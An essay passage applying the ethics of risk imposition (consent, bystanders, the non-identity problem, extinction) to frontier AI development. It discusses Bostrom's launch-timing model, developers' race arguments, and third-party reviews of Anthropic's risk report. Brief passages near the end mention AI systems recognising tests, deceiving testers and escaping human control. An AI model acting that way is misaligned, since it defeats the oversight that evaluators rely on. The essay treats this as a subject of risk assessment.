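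The benefit also affects the choice between operations. Operation A adds 6 points of surgical risk compared with B but removes 10 points of risk from the disease. That makes A better for the patient when the two risks count equally, though it would be rejected if surgical risk counted five times as much.

If operation C is available, however, the surgeon may not choose A, because both treat the disease equally well and A adds 6 points of risk. This is so even though A is much better than leaving the patient untreated. Nor may the surgeon choose A because it is quicker and leaves time for golf. Pilots who fly high for their own safety have a much more serious reason than golf, but they too need to justify the additional risk to civilians.

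If the patient is competent and refuses, the surgeon must not operate, even though C would cut the chance of death from 40 to 9 per cent. On Parry's account, the surgeon can then no longer justify operating by the benefit to the patient, though a benefit to someone else may still count. Parry imagines Bob, a hospital patient who can't move and refuses a medicine on religious grounds. A doctor must not pump it into the room as a gas to save Bob's life, but may perhaps do so to save the patient in the next bed from a lifelong disability.

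Bob is then much like a bystander, since he bears a burden for someone else's benefit. So it seems the extra weight should return for people who refuse. In the regime example, suppose some of the 10,000 refuse the bombing, and the dangers fall evenly on everyone. Saving the refusers no longer counts in favour of the bombing, and each of their deaths counts five times. The bombing becomes disproportionate once slightly more than 41 per cent refuse, even though most people still want it.

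### When some people's prospects get worse

A policy can reduce the average risk in a population while increasing the risk to some of its members. Suppose 1,000 people in a town have a disease that has a 30 per cent chance of killing each of them, and each of the other 9,000 has a 0.1 per cent chance of catching it and dying. A medicine removes the danger from the disease but kills 1 per cent of those who take it, and officials can deliver it only through the water supply. Adding it to the water would reduce expected deaths from 309 to 100.

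The ill would benefit greatly, but a healthy person's risk of death would rise tenfold, raising expected deaths among the healthy from 9 to 90. It would be misleading to call them beneficiaries just because the medicine protects them from a small danger. At a weight of five, the 81 additional deaths count as 405, which is more than the 290 lives the medicine would save among the ill. Officials who looked only at the average would miss this. They also couldn't defend the plan by saying that it improves everyone's prospects, since healthy people know they are healthy.

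Age can have the same effect even when everyone faces the same risk and is offered the same reward. Suppose a treatment immediately kills one person in ten and gives everyone else five extra years of life. An old person who would otherwise live 5 more years can expect 9 with the treatment, because a 90 per cent chance of 10 years is worth 9. A young person who would otherwise live 60 more years can expect only 58.5. If there are equal numbers of old and young, the average rises from 32.5 years to 33.75, but every young person's life expectancy falls.

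For each old person who gains 4 years, a young person loses 1.5. The treatment passes if we count these years equally, but if we give each lost year five times the weight, the loss becomes 7.5 and outweighs the gain. If people can take the treatment separately, the necessity test rules out imposing it on the young, because the old can have it without endangering them. The case is harder if everyone must receive the treatment when anyone does, because an old person's consent can't waive a young person's right.

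The young would also stand to benefit if the treatment gave them seven extra years instead of five. They could then expect 60.3 years, slightly more than without it. That would make the case for counting their risk without adjustment much stronger, but they could still refuse.

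## When the people at risk are not yet born

The people who will be alive in 2150 can't refuse a risk imposed on them now, the way a young person can refuse a risky treatment. They have threatened no one, so they can't be liable to be harmed, and whoever harms them will probably be dead before they can claim compensation. They therefore seem to deserve at least the protection that bystanders have.

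The delay itself doesn't seem to weaken future people's claim not to be harmed. Suppose a factory buries a drum of poison that takes 100 years to corrode and then kills ten children. None of them is alive when the factory buries it, but by the time the poison leaks, each has a right not to be killed. It would be strange to judge the factory more leniently than one whose drum leaks tomorrow. The difficulty is that many acts that endanger future people also determine who those people will be.

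### The non-identity problem

If your parents had conceived a child at a slightly different time, they would almost certainly have had a different child. In 1984 Derek Parfit showed how this complicates the ethics of long-term policies. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes one of his cases, in which a community depletes its resources instead of conserving them. Quality of life is slightly higher for two centuries than it would have been under conservation, and then much lower. The choice of policy affects which jobs people take, whom they meet and when they have children, so eventually everyone alive under depletion is someone who would not have existed under conservation. If their lives are still worth living, depletion has made none of them worse off. The non-identity problem is to explain what is wrong with a policy that makes no one worse off.

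McMahan argues in *Climate Change, War, and the Non-Identity Problem* (2021) that the answer can't be the rights of future people. Some philosophers think that catastrophic climate change would violate a right to a minimum level of well-being. McMahan replies that most people in history probably lived below any such level, yet their parents did not wrong them by having them. If we lower the minimum to what is possible in people's circumstances, the victims of climate change have no complaint, because those particular people could not have existed in better conditions.

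Others appeal to rights against specific harms, such as being killed by a flood. McMahan responds with the case of a woman who can conceive only by taking a fertility pill that will kill her child at 60. Taking it seems permissible, although the child will have a right not to be killed. McMahan infers that this right doesn't cover killings that were necessary for the victim to have a life worth living. Now suppose a couple take a pill to make sex more pleasurable. It delays conception, so they have a different child than they otherwise would have, and it will kill that child at 60. This seems wrong, even though the pill affects their child just as the fertility pill affects the woman's. The difference is that the couple could easily have had another child who would live longer.

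On this account, an identity-changing act is wrong because a better alternative is available. This resembles a failure of necessity, except that the people who would have been better off are not the people who suffer the harm.

Parfit thought that the non-identity problem affects why an act is wrong but not how seriously wrong it is, a position he called the No-Difference View. McMahan tests this view with two cases. In Twenty Murders, a wrongdoer is about to kill 20 people aged 50 who would otherwise live to 80. In Twenty Shorter Lives, he is about to cause 20 people to be born who will die at 50, in place of 20 different people who would live to 80. In each case, the only way to stop him will also kill a bystander. Both wrongs result in 600 fewer years of life, but McMahan thinks the bystander's death is proportionate to preventing the murders and doubts that it is proportionate to preventing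 the shorter lives.

If McMahan is right, it is harder to justify harming living people for the sake of a better-off future population. The objection to damaging the future is then also weaker than it seemed, which McMahan finds distressing.

Michael Otsuka has tried to strengthen the objection. One person's emissions affect the identities of relatively few people, so most of those they harm would have existed anyway. Otsuka cites John Broome's estimate that the lifetime emissions of a typical person in a rich country shorten other people's lives by about four months in total. McMahan replies that this is only about a thousandth of a second for each of 10 billion people. But emissions slightly raise the chance that a storm or heatwave will kill somebody, rather than shortening every life equally. A one-in-90 chance of killing someone 30 years early is an expected loss of four months of life,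 and that isn't a trivial risk to impose. McMahan thinks the chance that one person's emissions make a storm more destructive is negligible, but the example of the factory that endangered a billion people shows why small chances still count.

### Which outcomes a right can cover

A right against harm clearly covers people who would have existed whatever we did and whom our act makes worse off. This includes the ten poisoned children if burying the drum did not affect who was born. The right also plausibly covers people whose lives are too bad to be worth living, even if they would not otherwise have existed.

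The right is much harder to extend to people who have worthwhile lives in a damaged world if the policy that damaged it also led to their existence. They may suffer injury and disease because of what we did. If McMahan is correct, we did something wrong without infringing their rights.

Extinction is different again, because the later generations never exist. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why it might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise people psychologically. Finneron-Burns argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. According to Beard and Kaczmarek's *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2020), Finneron-Burns, Frick and T. M. Scanlon all deny that people can have an interest in being brought into existence.

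A sudden disaster that killed everyone would infringe the rights of about eight billion living people, who are bystanders in the ordinary sense. But extinction might infringe nobody's rights if it happened because everyone freely chose not to have children.

Kaczmarek and Beard suggest that even a peaceful extinction could wrong people in the past. On their Unfinished Business Account, if someone makes a great sacrifice so that we can achieve a greater good, we wrong that person by failing to promote it. Finneron-Burns objects that we aren't obliged to do something just because it would make a sacrifice more worthwhile. This objection seems fair, since a grandson doesn't have to become a pianist because his grandmother worked herself to exhaustion to pay for piano lessons that nobody asked for.

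### Liability for acts that wrong no one

On the usual accounts, a person becomes liable to be harmed by threatening to wrong someone. Bowen and Goodrich (2025), in *In defense of no one*, give the example of Alma, who ought to conserve resources but chooses to deplete them, so that different and much worse-off people will be living several centuries from now. If the depletion wrongs no one, the usual accounts imply that nobody is liable to be harmed to prevent it. Bowen and Goodrich think Alma is liable to some harm if that would prevent the depletion, even though she wrongs nobody.

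Bowen and Goodrich give two reasons to reject the reply that harming Alma would only be the lesser evil. First, we owe compensation to people we harm as the lesser evil, but we surely wouldn't owe it to Alma. Second, suppose a bomb could prevent the effects of the depletion but would injure either Alma or an uninvolved person, Bea, as a side effect. If both kept their full rights and the injuries would be equally bad, we would have no reason to injure Alma rather than Bea. Yet it seems clear that Alma should be the one injured.

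Bowen and Goodrich propose that a person can be liable only if their act is impermissible, all things considered. Impermissibility alone does not establish liability, and any harm imposed on the person must still be proportionate, so a minor wrong might make someone liable only to feeling a little guilty. They suggest that someone who chooses to cause human extinction could be liable even if the act is wrong because of the value lost rather than because it violates anyone's rights.

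When an act changes who will exist, Alma may therefore lose a right even though the future people never had one against her. Her loss strengthens the case for stopping her without strengthening their case for protection. It doesn't affect the rights of anyone else who is hurt when she is stopped. *Preventive Environmental Wars* (2019) argues that preventing climate change can be a just cause for war even if future people's rights don't provide that cause. Such a war would also kill civilians, who keep all their rights, so it would still need a lesser-evil justification.

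The example is persuasive partly because Bowen and Goodrich stipulate that depletion is wrong. David Boonin denies that acts like Alma's are impermissible, and most real disputes about long-term policy are about whether such acts are wrong. Someone who used force because of a mistaken forecast would wrong a person who was not liable. It is also unclear how much harm Alma is liable to. McMahan thinks the wrongdoer in Twenty Shorter Lives is liable to great harm, but that killing him may be disproportionate.

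### What very large numbers do to the threshold

Philosophers disagree about how bad it would be if future generations never existed. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes an antinatalist view on which we ought to choose extinction even if the additional people would all be happy and make nobody else worse off. At the other extreme, Nick Bostrom calculates that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. His figure implies at least 10,000 trillion future lives.

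A much smaller number of future people is enough to exceed the threshold. Suppose that eight billion people are alive, that ten trillion more will live if humanity survives, and that k is 5. One project would kill a million bystanders but lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, and another would raise that risk by the same amount.

| | Only living people count | Future lives count too |
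|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved by lowering the risk | 8,000 | 10,008,000 |
| Lives that must be saved to justify killing a million bystanders | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Is the killing justified? | No | Yes |
| Lives that must be saved to justify raising the risk | 40,000 | 10,040,000 |

In the last figure in the right-hand column, only the lives of living people get extra weight, because people who never exist have no right that extinction could infringe. If their lives were also weighted like a bystander's, the figure would be about 50 million.

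Anyone who cites ten trillion future lives to excuse a killing must also count them against every project that adds to the risk of extinction. Some projects would both lower and raise that risk. Suppose one lowers it by three in a million by protecting against one danger, and raises it by two in a million by creating another. If future lives count equally on both sides, the project saves 10 million of them on balance, far more than the weighted loss of 56,000 among the living. But if the project added four in a million instead of two, it would lose 10 million future lives on balance. Nobody can measure risks that precisely, so the conclusion could depend entirely on which estimate is chosen.

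Few people will accept that a one-in-a-million reduction in risk justifies killing a million people. The necessity test rules out the killing if a harmless programme would achieve 99 per cent of the reduction, because the remaining 1 per cent is worth only about 100,000 lives. Without such a programme, the killing would pass the test.

A fixed discount on possible lives doesn't solve the problem, though McMahan's doubts about the No-Difference View might suggest giving those lives less weight. Discounting Bostrom's figure by 99.9 per cent would still leave ten trillion lives to count.

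A more promising response is that the value of creating future people cannot override a living person's right, although it can still count against risks that people take for profit or convenience. The reason is that the person killed would have a complaint, whereas people who never exist would not. On this view, we may still kill one person to stop a disaster that would kill eight billion living people. The view is less attractive if a contaminant will make every child born from now on infertile, and removing it would kill one bystander. We could count the grief and hardship of the last generation but not the loss of everyone who would have come later, though many people would think that loss was reason enough to remove the contaminant.

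### The paralysis argument

A strict constraint on harming future people also threatens to forbid almost everything. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) consider someone who drives to the supermarket for milk and slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so the trip may well lead to the birth of someone who would not otherwise have existed. That person will in turn affect other people's journeys. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in 1,000 are fatal, so each additional motorist has roughly a 1 per cent chance of being in a fatal one. Over the centuries, the trip could cause thousands of deaths and prevent about as many.

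A consequentialist can treat these expected deaths as cancelling out, but someone who gives extra weight to causing harm cannot. If each death the driver causes counts five times as much as a death prevented, causing 1,000 deaths and preventing 1,000 others leaves a balance of −4,000, which is much worse than going without milk. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the trip to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. Rolling them earns you a dollar but also either saves a life or kills someone, and you have no idea which. It seems clear that you shouldn't roll them. By the same reasoning, you should do as little as possible for the rest of your life. MacAskill and Mogensen find this absurd and conclude that deontologists must change their view.

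The non-identity problem offers only limited help. The additional motorists can't complain about the trip that led to their existence, but many of the people they run over would have existed anyway, and those people can complain. MacAskill and Mogensen expect hundreds or thousands of years to pass before everyone affected by an act also owes their existence to it.

James Lenman thinks we should ordinarily disregard effects that even a conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that this requires a probability cut-off, and that any fixed cut-off would treat a small chance of killing a million people like the same chance of killing one. Other philosophers would exclude harms that result from someone else's choices, but a person who sells weapons to a murderous dictator seems to do harm. A complicated chain of causes doesn't seem to matter either. If pressing a button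 starts a machine with millions of hidden parts and the machine kills someone, whoever pressed the button has killed that person.

*Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* proposes a narrower idea of causing harm. We may blame an arms trader for a murder, but we don't blame every supplier whose work helped make it possible. This fits ordinary speech, though we still have to explain where to draw the line between causing a harm and merely contributing to it.

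One could also limit the constraint to harms the agent intends or uses as a means. The driver intends no deaths and so may buy the milk. The blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) credits this reply to David O'Brien, but objects that most deontologists also think it wrong to run over one person on the way to rescuing five, even if that death is only a side effect. The reply would similarly remove the extra protection the workman on the side track is supposed to have.

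MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that staying at home counts as causing whatever follows, even though it affects the future too. If Henry lies still while settling dust completes a circuit and sets off an explosion, he seems to let the victim die rather than kill him. They aren't certain that the argument requires people to keep still, but if it doesn't, they suspect it requires something almost as bad.

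Frick's approach to risk seems to offer a better defence of the trip. Before setting out, the driver has no reason to think the trip more likely to kill any particular person than to save them, so it makes nobody's prospects worse. MacAskill and Mogensen object with Frances Kamm's example of an ambulance that will automatically run over a pedestrian if this is necessary to save more patients on board. Buying the ambulance might improve everyone's prospects, but they think it would be impermissible for a community to use it. The cases differ somewhat, because the community knows when and how the ambulance will kill, while the driver has no evidence connecting the trip to any death. A more serious problem is that this defence would permit rolling the dice if everyone were equally likely to be killed or saved. But it would not excuse a project with a known chance of killing everyone, unless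 the project offered each person enough in return.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer another solution. If an act aims to improve the whole long-term future, for instance by reducing the risk of a catastrophic pandemic, its expected benefits may outweigh the unforeseeable harms. Deontologists could then act, but only if they devoted their lives to posterity. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that consequentialism is just as demanding. Their solution could also permit someone to do a great deal if they wrongly expect a dangerous project to lower the risk of extinction. Lazar's reasonable-agent standard would help prevent this.

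## Which standard AI development must meet

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, lists the dangers of its work in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). They include losing control of AI systems, the use of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Häggström goes further and puts the current risk that AI will wipe out humanity well into double-digit percentages. A company that takes such risks needs a justification that it could give to people who have never heard of it.

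### What developers hope to achieve

The most familiar claimed benefit is medical. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people in nearly every kind of thinking) could find ways to reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from medical causes.

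Advanced AI might also protect us from other existential risks, for instance by helping governments avoid wars or counter new biological weapons. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger of building such AI against the dangers that persist until we have it. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In this model, selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks, which is worrying if they are the ones who decide.

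The remaining benefit is forestalling less careful developers. Amodei argues that refusing to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers, and that a responsible company can push its competitors to be more careful.

A benefit supports a project only to the extent that the project adds to it. If a cure for cancer would arrive two years later without the project, only the lives saved in those two years count in the project's favor. A project's contribution to preventing war is the risk of war it removes minus any it creates. A careful developer's effort to forestall a careless rival is a benefit only if it reduces the total risk, which depends on how the rival responds.

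Some people would also count the happiness of AIs as a benefit. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemical guest essay in AI Frontiers, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. It cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they expect AIs to be morally superior. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. But the essay is correct that such a benefit could not justify the risk, at least if creating happy beings can't override a living person's right.

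### Who bears the risk

Suppose a company called Rival is about to release a system that its managers know could kill everyone. The managers are threatening to wrong people and are probably liable to some defensive harm on all four accounts of liability. It would therefore be easier for a government to justify seizing Rival's computers than a hospital's.

A competitor that builds its own dangerous system can't use this justification. If the system goes wrong, it will kill Rival's managers along with people who had no part in the race, such as schoolchildren in Lima. Even if a million people were liable for their part in a reckless race, they would be only one in 8,000 of the people at risk. Their liability doesn't extend to everyone else, just as an attacker's liability doesn't extend to a passerby injured by the defender's grenade.

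People don't give up their rights by using AI products, either. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe doesn't consent to a catastrophe, just as someone who boards a plane doesn't consent to being shot down.

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker argues that it is hypocritical to object to AI development because it endangers others, since we all endanger others when we drive to work or pass on the flu. Decker adds that anyone who starts arguing about the size of the risk has accepted consequentialism. But if a drive to the airport has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a pedestrian, a 10 per cent chance of killing that pedestrian is a million times greater. Threshold deontologists, who are not consequentialists, also care about this difference, while giving extra weight to the harm they impose.

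Quong's defence of careful driving would help developers more, but it requires a practice that gives everyone's interests equal weight. Driving comes reasonably close, since most people benefit from it and legislatures have decided who may drive, how fast and with what insurance. AI development does not yet have comparable rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, discussed below, Amodei is still proposing the main ones. Until such rules exist, developers need a lesser-evil justification.

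### Surgery or a taxi ride

Bostrom compares superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may die on the operating table but will die before long without the operation. In Bostrom's simplest model, people alive today can expect another 40 years without superintelligence. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy as long as

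(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 per cent.

The comparison makes everyone alive a beneficiary, like the surgeon's patient, and a beneficiary's risk may need no extra weight. Even if we treat people as bystanders and give triple weight to each year they lose, the extra weight hardly affects proportionality when the promised benefit is large enough. The limit falls only from 97 to 92 per cent if success brings 1,400 years of life, but from 33 to 14 per cent if it brings 20 extra years.

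Häggström compares AI development to a taxi ride. The driver reaches a bridge that is starting to open and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing the passenger and the passenger's two closest relatives, who are also in the car. Nobody sensible would agree. Häggström accepts that AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, but replies that the stakes are also vastly greater and the odds are unknown.

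The taxi driver at least asks for the passengers' consent, as a surgeon asks for a patient's. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. On Parry's account, a developer can't count the benefit to people who refuse, and harm to them should probably be weighted as harm to bystanders. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and success would add 20 years. If nobody refuses, each person's expected gain is 16 years and expected loss is 8, so the project is proportionate. It becomes disproportionate once a quarter of the population refuse.

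If success would bring 1,400 years of life, however, 98 per cent would have to refuse. The hopes of one person in 50 hardly seem to justify a one-in-five chance of killing everyone else against their will. The calculation has this result because a person's thousandth year counts as much as their fiftieth. The case for waiting becomes stronger in a later version of the model, where Bostrom lets additional years count for less.

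Participants in this debate are guessing how many people would refuse the risk. Decker believes that everyone alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Häggström expects most people to find it absurd to risk an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. Neither cites a survey. A survey would need to state the probability of disaster and include the option of waiting, because people who would accept a 10 per cent risk to escape certain death might refuse it if waiting a few years would reduce it to 2 per cent.

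Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive and leaves future generations for later work. Häggström thinks this omits something that matters to living people too, since many of them want humanity to continue after they die.

### How long to wait

Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch superintelligence. This makes it relevant to necessity, because waiting is the obvious less harmful alternative. Let p₀ be the risk of an immediate launch and r the rate at which safety research reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The wait that gives people the longest life expectancy is

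t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is negative, the best time to launch is now.

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent today and research halves it every year, so that r is about 0.69. The best time to launch is then in about two and a half years, when the risk will have fallen to 3.4 per cent. Launching today would still be much better for people than never launching, so it is proportionate in this model. But it is unnecessarily dangerous, even if everyone is a willing beneficiary and their risk gets no extra weight.

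If a successful AI launch would save everyone who would otherwise die, each year of delay would mean about 62 million deaths, at 170,000 a day. That is a little under 0.8 per cent of the world's population, so a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of extinction by at least about 0.8 percentage points. This calculation counts a death from disease as equal to a death that a developer causes. If a death caused by a developer counts three times as much, a reduction of about 0.26 points is enough.

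Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, a plan he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström finds this disclaimer too convenient and worries that policymakers will take Bostrom's calculations literally.

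### Whether the public must agree

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would not halt AI development over a risk of extinction below 2 per cent. He calls the highest risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and he defends his figure by arguing that AI may save us from other dangers. A Faust parameter may be a reasonable guide to risking one's own life, but it can't settle whether someone may impose that risk on people who would accept only a much lower one.

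Häggström wants collective consent from a solid majority of humanity. He doesn't think every individual should have a veto, because that would prohibit almost any project that affects a great many people. He says a democratic decision would need elections in which well-informed voters treated AI risk as a central issue.

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, similarly calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it.

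The two conditions, scientific consensus and public support, address different parts of a lesser-evil justification. Scientific consensus would be good evidence that a reasonable person could judge the risk to be low, which is the standard Lazar recommends. Public support matters because people can accept a risk to themselves, but a majority can't waive a minority's rights. If 60 per cent of the world's people agreed to superintelligence, 3.2 billion would not have agreed, and developers would still need to justify imposing the risk on them. Majority support can make that easier, because harms to unwilling people count for more and there would be fewer such people, but it doesn't replace the comparison of harms and benefits.

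Dying people could object that a prohibition sacrifices them to other people's caution. They have a powerful reason to want faster progress, and the deaths that delay causes must count. But they have no right to have billions of other people risk their lives for a cure, just as the five people on the main track have no right to the workman's death.

### The plea that someone else will build it

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, described this dilemma in November 2025, when he was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. He thinks there is a double-digit chance that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building will destroy humanity's future. In his view, no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone, and the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk. He suspects that even people who care only about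 themselves would do better to delay superintelligence for at least a few years.

Carlsmith concludes that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may otherwise build it. He would support a well-designed global ban until researchers know much more about safety, though he had not signed the Statement because he wanted to think more about its requirement of public support. He joined Anthropic because he thinks the world is better off with the company than without it. He expects it to do useful safety research, share evidence of danger and argue for regulation, and he believes these benefits outweigh its contribution to the race.

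This position is consistent, because a person can think that nobody should have a certain power and still prefer that a careful person hold it. But Carlsmith's judgment that Anthropic is "net positive in expectation" is weaker than a lesser-evil justification. It means that the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, which would be enough if everyone at risk were a willing beneficiary. If the people at risk count as bystanders, the benefits must exceed the harms by a wide margin. Carlsmith recognises that an act with good expected results may still be impermissible, and he relies on an intuition that it is right for at least some safety researchers to work at AI companies.

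The size of the benefit also depends on how much a careful company speeds up its rivals. Suppose a careless developer working without competition would create a 10 per cent risk of extinction. A careful company then enters, with an even chance of finishing first and a 4 per cent risk if it does. If competition makes the careless developer cut corners and raises its risk to 14 per cent, the average risk is 9 per cent, so the careful company has helped a little. If the careless developer's risk rises to 18 per cent instead, the average is 11 per cent, and the careful company has made things worse.

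In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that a leading company has more power to raise standards but also accelerates the field. As evidence that raising standards works, he says that job candidates have often chosen Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies become much more interested in the practice once they hear this. This plausibly explains how one company can influence others, but it doesn't show whether that influence outweighs the acceleration.

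If every developer would stop provided the others did, none of them can plead that the race is unavoidable, because together they could end it. Carlsmith replies that some developers would carry on whatever the others did. That makes the plea more credible, but a company that uses it should be able to name the rival and explain why an agreement would not restrain it. "Authoritarian states" is too vague if the state in question might accept a verified limit.

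Haeg's point about past choices applies to developers who helped to start the race. Like the Engineer who tore up the safe track, they may develop AI if doing so really is the lesser evil, but they have wronged the people whose safer options they removed. Since they could not compensate anyone after an extinction, they must make amends beforehand by trying to restore those options.

Amodei's first essay proposes steps of this kind. He wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, democratic governments to work with industry to control the pace of AI, and the United States to seek coordination with China on safety. A company that sincerely supports such measures has a better claim to be acting under constraint than one that lobbies against them while citing pressure from its rivals.

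### The size of the risk

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic assesses the dangers from its own models, including misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. It also lists reasons it could be wrong: the models might be more capable than they appear, dangerous tendencies might emerge suddenly as models grow, and models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

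METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the assessment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

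The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the document, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access to private data for a later review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rates the risk from the mid-July models as low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

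The two reviews give Anthropic some support for having built those models, but much less for building their successors. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, that reason weakens as models become more capable. "Low" is also too vague for a marginal comparison, since it could describe a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone, which amounts to 800,000 expected deaths.

More testing may not solve the problem soon. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because training has taught it to pass, and Cotra thinks it is hard to set a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. Häggström calls much of this testing circular, because it works only if the model is not deceiving the testers,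 which is part of what they are trying to find out.

The risk is hard to measure, so critics can't establish a double-digit probability by these methods either. Häggström argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system. That seems right, because they choose to impose the danger on others, and the chance of correcting a mistake afterward is much smaller than with most dangerous products. The developer's own estimate also deserves some suspicion. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, released a statement about the company's risk-taking that now has more than 1,000 signatories. People who own such shares may judge the risk honestly,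 but they stand to lose money if they judge it to be too high.

### Whether delay is available

In his second essay, from November 2026, Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are great. He believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he thinks the industry must slow down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model, which is evidence that some delay is possible.

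The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and applies to pretraining, the first stage of building a new model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it, and that no incident had forced the decision. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months.

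Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The gap is understandable if a long wait would let a competitor that did not wait take the lead. It also shows that Anthropic thinks a longer wait is desirable but needs a rule that binds everyone.

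Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed a later stage of training after a series of misalignment incidents. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) describes heads of several of the largest AI companies supporting a slower pace. Publicly supporting a slowdown is easier than slowing down, but it makes it harder for any of these companies to claim that the others would never agree.

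A leading company can't claim that it has no alternative to full speed, because it can delay by some weeks or months on its own, and perhaps for longer if others cooperate. A six-week delay would be worth it even if the whole field slowed down with Anthropic and every cure arrived six weeks later. About 7 million people would die in that time, which is 0.09 per cent of the world's population. To be worth it, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 0.09 percentage points if all deaths count equally, or by 0.03 points if deaths that AI causes count three times as much.

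Longer pauses could backfire. Bostrom warns that work might move to secret programmes or the military, or that computing power might accumulate during a pause and make progress more sudden when the pause ends. He thinks a pause in which the leader uses up its lead avoids many of these dangers, though it lasts only until a competitor catches up. These dangers are reasons to compare particular kinds of delay with particular ways of continuing, but they don't show that every delay is worse than none.

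Amodei says developers can change the chance of disaster by how they build AI, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. But if Amodei is right that developers can change the odds, a developer can't defend a dangerous method by pointing to the benefits of AI in general. It has to show that a safer method would not have achieved enough of those benefits.

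### A choice between two projects

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company can pursue only one of two projects. Project G is more ambitious. It adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction but removes 3.5 points by improving defences against pandemics and forestalling a careless rival. Project N is slower and uses less capable systems. It adds 0.2 points and removes 2.5.

| | Project G | Project N | Difference |
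|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Risk added | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Risk added, at a weight of 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

If the added risk counts at face value, the company may choose G, because one extra point of benefit outweighs 0.8 extra points of risk. If the added risk is multiplied by three, the company may not choose G, because the extra risk then counts as 2.4 points. G is still better than doing nothing, since 3.5 is more than 3.

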